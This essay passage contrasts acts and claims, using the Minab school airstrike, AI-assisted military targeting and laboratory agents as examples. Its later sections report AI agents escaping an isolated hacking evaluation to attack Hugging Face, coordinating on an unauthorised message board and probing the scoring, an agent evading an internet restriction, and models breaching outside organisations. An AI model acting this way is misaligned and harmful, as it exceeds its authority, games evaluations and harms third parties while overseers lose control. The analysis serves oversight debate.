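On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, an airstrike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab during lessons. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) cites a count by the investigative outlet Drop Site News of at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed.

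The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval base, which the United States was attacking that day. A fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink, according to a New York Times report in Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). People briefed on the military's preliminary inquiry told the Times that officers at US Central Command had set the coordinates using old Defense Intelligence Agency data that still labelled the building as military.

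The missile seems to have worked. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) inferred from the direct hits on separate buildings that the attackers had used accurate guided munitions, and UN investigators later concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. The officer's limits on area, duration and number would have made no difference, because they apply to the weapon and would not have corrected the faulty record.

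An analyst noticed the error in 2019 and recorded that the site had changed, but the software the analyst used had no connection to the official target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, adds that analysts reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. The correction never reached the people relying on the original claim, as happens with many retracted medical trials. In this case, though, the correction only had to reach people within a single government, so nobody had to track down strangers.

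Warnings did reach the commanders, according to three people who spoke to CNN. They said that the platform for developing targets displayed alerts about records that needed rechecking, and that commanders ignored the alerts for "expediency" (The New Arab, *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, 2026). *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first and left fixed sites largely unverified. A company that attached automatic warnings to everything built on a withdrawn finding could run into the same problem, because readers may not have time to act on them.

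Records can become wrong with age even if nobody makes a new mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the fixed sites on a list of 1,000 stop being military each year. After one year, about 20 records are wrong. After ten years without an update, about 183 are wrong (1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%). Spending more time reviewing each record when it was made would not have prevented many of these errors, because the records were correct then. Checking the records again just before use would have caught them.

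President Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike. NPR has since confirmed that the preliminary inquiry found the United States responsible, but the government has not publicly accepted responsibility. In October 2026, Pentagon officials were planning to hold back the full report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

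According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a UN fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. In the mission's view, the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, had not adequately verified it, and had acted recklessly, knowing there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The leaked accounts of the American inquiry emphasise the old database entry rather than the commander, but both explanations could be true. The mission's findings are not legally binding, and the White House and the State Department rejected them, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

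### Whether AI chose the school

Critics blamed AI within days. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* asked investigators to examine how the military might have used AI to gather intelligence, choose targets and take precautions.

There is good evidence that the United States used AI in the wider campaign. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources, to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Anthropic's Claude works inside Maven. The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but officials told The New York Times that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not create targets directly.

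Nobody has shown that AI picked the school. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Albergotti's sources thought that AI might have prevented the strike, since an internet search would have turned up the school.

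Bloomberg's later reporting gives AI a larger role. *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that, according to officials familiar with their work, Pentagon investigators identified failures including outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. The two accounts are compatible if people created the false record and AI helped turn it into a strike before anyone checked it. This is the most plausible reading of the evidence so far, but it relies on anonymous sources, and only the full report could confirm it.

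### Acts inside a laboratory

Much laboratory work is more like a strike than a report. Suppose the team head's company also gives an AI research agent an automated furnace and asks it to make better battery materials. A manager restricts it to one furnace, a list of approved powders, 50 grams at a time and twelve hours, and a technician can cut the power. The manager's limits match the officer's limits on area, target type, number and duration, and they work for the same reason, since any fire would start at the furnace.

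Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* divides control over weapons among developers, commanders who restrict the area, period and targets, and operators who guide, observe and terminate. A laboratory has equivalents of all three. The article rates the operator's contribution as the smallest, because people tire, defer to the machine and cannot keep up with it. For the same reasons, a technician watching a furnace would probably control it less effectively than limits the manager set beforehand.

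A large training run also happens in a particular place, starts on a particular date and can be shut off. Stopping one is easier than stopping a strike, since the company loses money and time but can often resume from a saved copy. Releasing a model's weights is harder to classify. Someone decides to do it on a particular day and can decide against it until then, but afterwards anyone can copy the files and use them for any purpose.

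| Act | Where and when the direct effects occur | Whether people can stop it after it starts |
|---|---|---|
| Drone attack | In the square, within ninety minutes | Yes, until shortly before each impact |
| Furnace experiment | In the laboratory, within twelve hours | Yes, while the furnace is running |
| Training run | Mostly in the data centre, over weeks or months | Yes, at any point |
| Release of weights | Anywhere, with no end date | No, once others have copies |

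Limits on area and duration therefore give little control over an act unless its effects are limited and it has a definite beginning. Releasing model weights is like laying a mine or publishing a finding in that the act has a definite beginning but its effects are open-ended.

The furnace experiment also produces a claim. If the agent reports that a new material holds 20% more charge, the manager's limits on powder and hours do not make the figure correct, and other companies may design batteries around it.

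### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 an AI test harmed an outside company. Between 11 and 13 July, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models and datasets. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that a swarm of its own agents had probably done it and moved to contain them. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

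The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities and were supposed to be isolated. METR's *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were trying more to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked than to steal the answers.

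The intrusion had a place, a duration of about three days and a victim that could report it. The conditions for weapons apply to it with little adjustment:

- **Area.** The isolated test environment was meant to do what the officer's square does, and the agents got out of it. A drone's fuel limits how far it can go even if its software fails, but an agent that gets onto the internet has no such limit, so the boundary has to be stronger than the drone's.
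- **Number.** OpenAI chose how many agents to run, as the officer chose three strikes. With ten agents, 700 could not have joined in.
- **Mission.** Nobody had asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, which is the kind of change that measure C in the December 2025 text is meant to prevent.
- **Deactivation.** OpenAI was able to shut its agents down, but it connected them to the attack only a week after the attack had ended.

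OpenAI acted sooner in September. The Press Trust of India reported that month that an agent in a training run got around an internet restriction on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models until it had better safeguards. An army would be doing the same thing if it grounded every drone of one type after a malfunction.

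Acts in research can still go unnoticed for months. On 30 July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, with some breaches dating back to April. But once someone looked, they had an organisation, a date and a log to examine, far more than the hospital has when its model gives a patient a false answer.

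The Hugging Face case also involved a claim, because an evaluation is supposed to produce a finding about what a model can do. If agents learn how the scoring works and use that knowledge, the score may be wrong even after engineers have repaired every computer the agents entered.

### Acts and claims

These cases suggest drawing the line between acts and claims rather than between war and research. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* illustrates a similar distinction with a holiday, in which one AI tool suggests the best time to visit Italy and another books the flights and the hotel. Even bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it, whereas a booking takes effect at once. On this view, the drone strike and the furnace experiment are both acts, while the record of the school in Minab and the method for removing deception are both claims.

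The strike in Minab was precise, but the claim behind it was false. The same thing happened in 1999, when the CIA used old maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three people. Each group relied on someone else to have checked, which is also how a faulty setting becomes the default in a company's training code.

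The strongest objection is that in war a claim is tied to a decision to use force, while a research finding can do harm without any such decision. The record of the school was false for about ten years and killed nobody until officers approved a strike on 28 February. Article 57 requires verification before an attack and identifies who should have done it. The UN mission could call the attack reckless because someone had decided to carry it out despite a known risk.

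Critics of the acts-and-claims line can add that military claims are easier to check. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a play area at the school appears on Google Earth as early as 2017. An analyst could have settled the matter in an hour, so the failure in Minab was largely due to speed and priorities. The team head could spend a year on her claim without settling it. But this difference only loosely matches the division between military and research claims. It is hard to check from a distance whether a particular man in Gaza is a militant, while a computer can check some mathematical proofs completely.

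The link between a strike and a human decision is also weaker in practice than in law. It ensures that someone approves each strike, but not that the person examines the claim behind it. If 20 reviewers each worked twelve hours and divided 1,000 targets among them, they would have about 14 minutes per target. The officers who described Lavender spoke of 20 seconds per target. Under such time pressure, the commander is much like a research team head who approves a method without reading the code, although the commander's mistake can kill people the same day.

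Companies can create similar ties by requiring whoever approves a model's release to recheck the main claims about its safety. That would catch some false findings that nobody had questioned since they entered the shared code. It would not cover findings used outside the company, and many uses of a finding never lead to a release. By contrast, a claim can lead to a strike only if someone decides to attack, even if that person does the job badly. Staff at the hospital whose model misled a patient may never have heard of the team head's method, and nobody there decided to rely on it.
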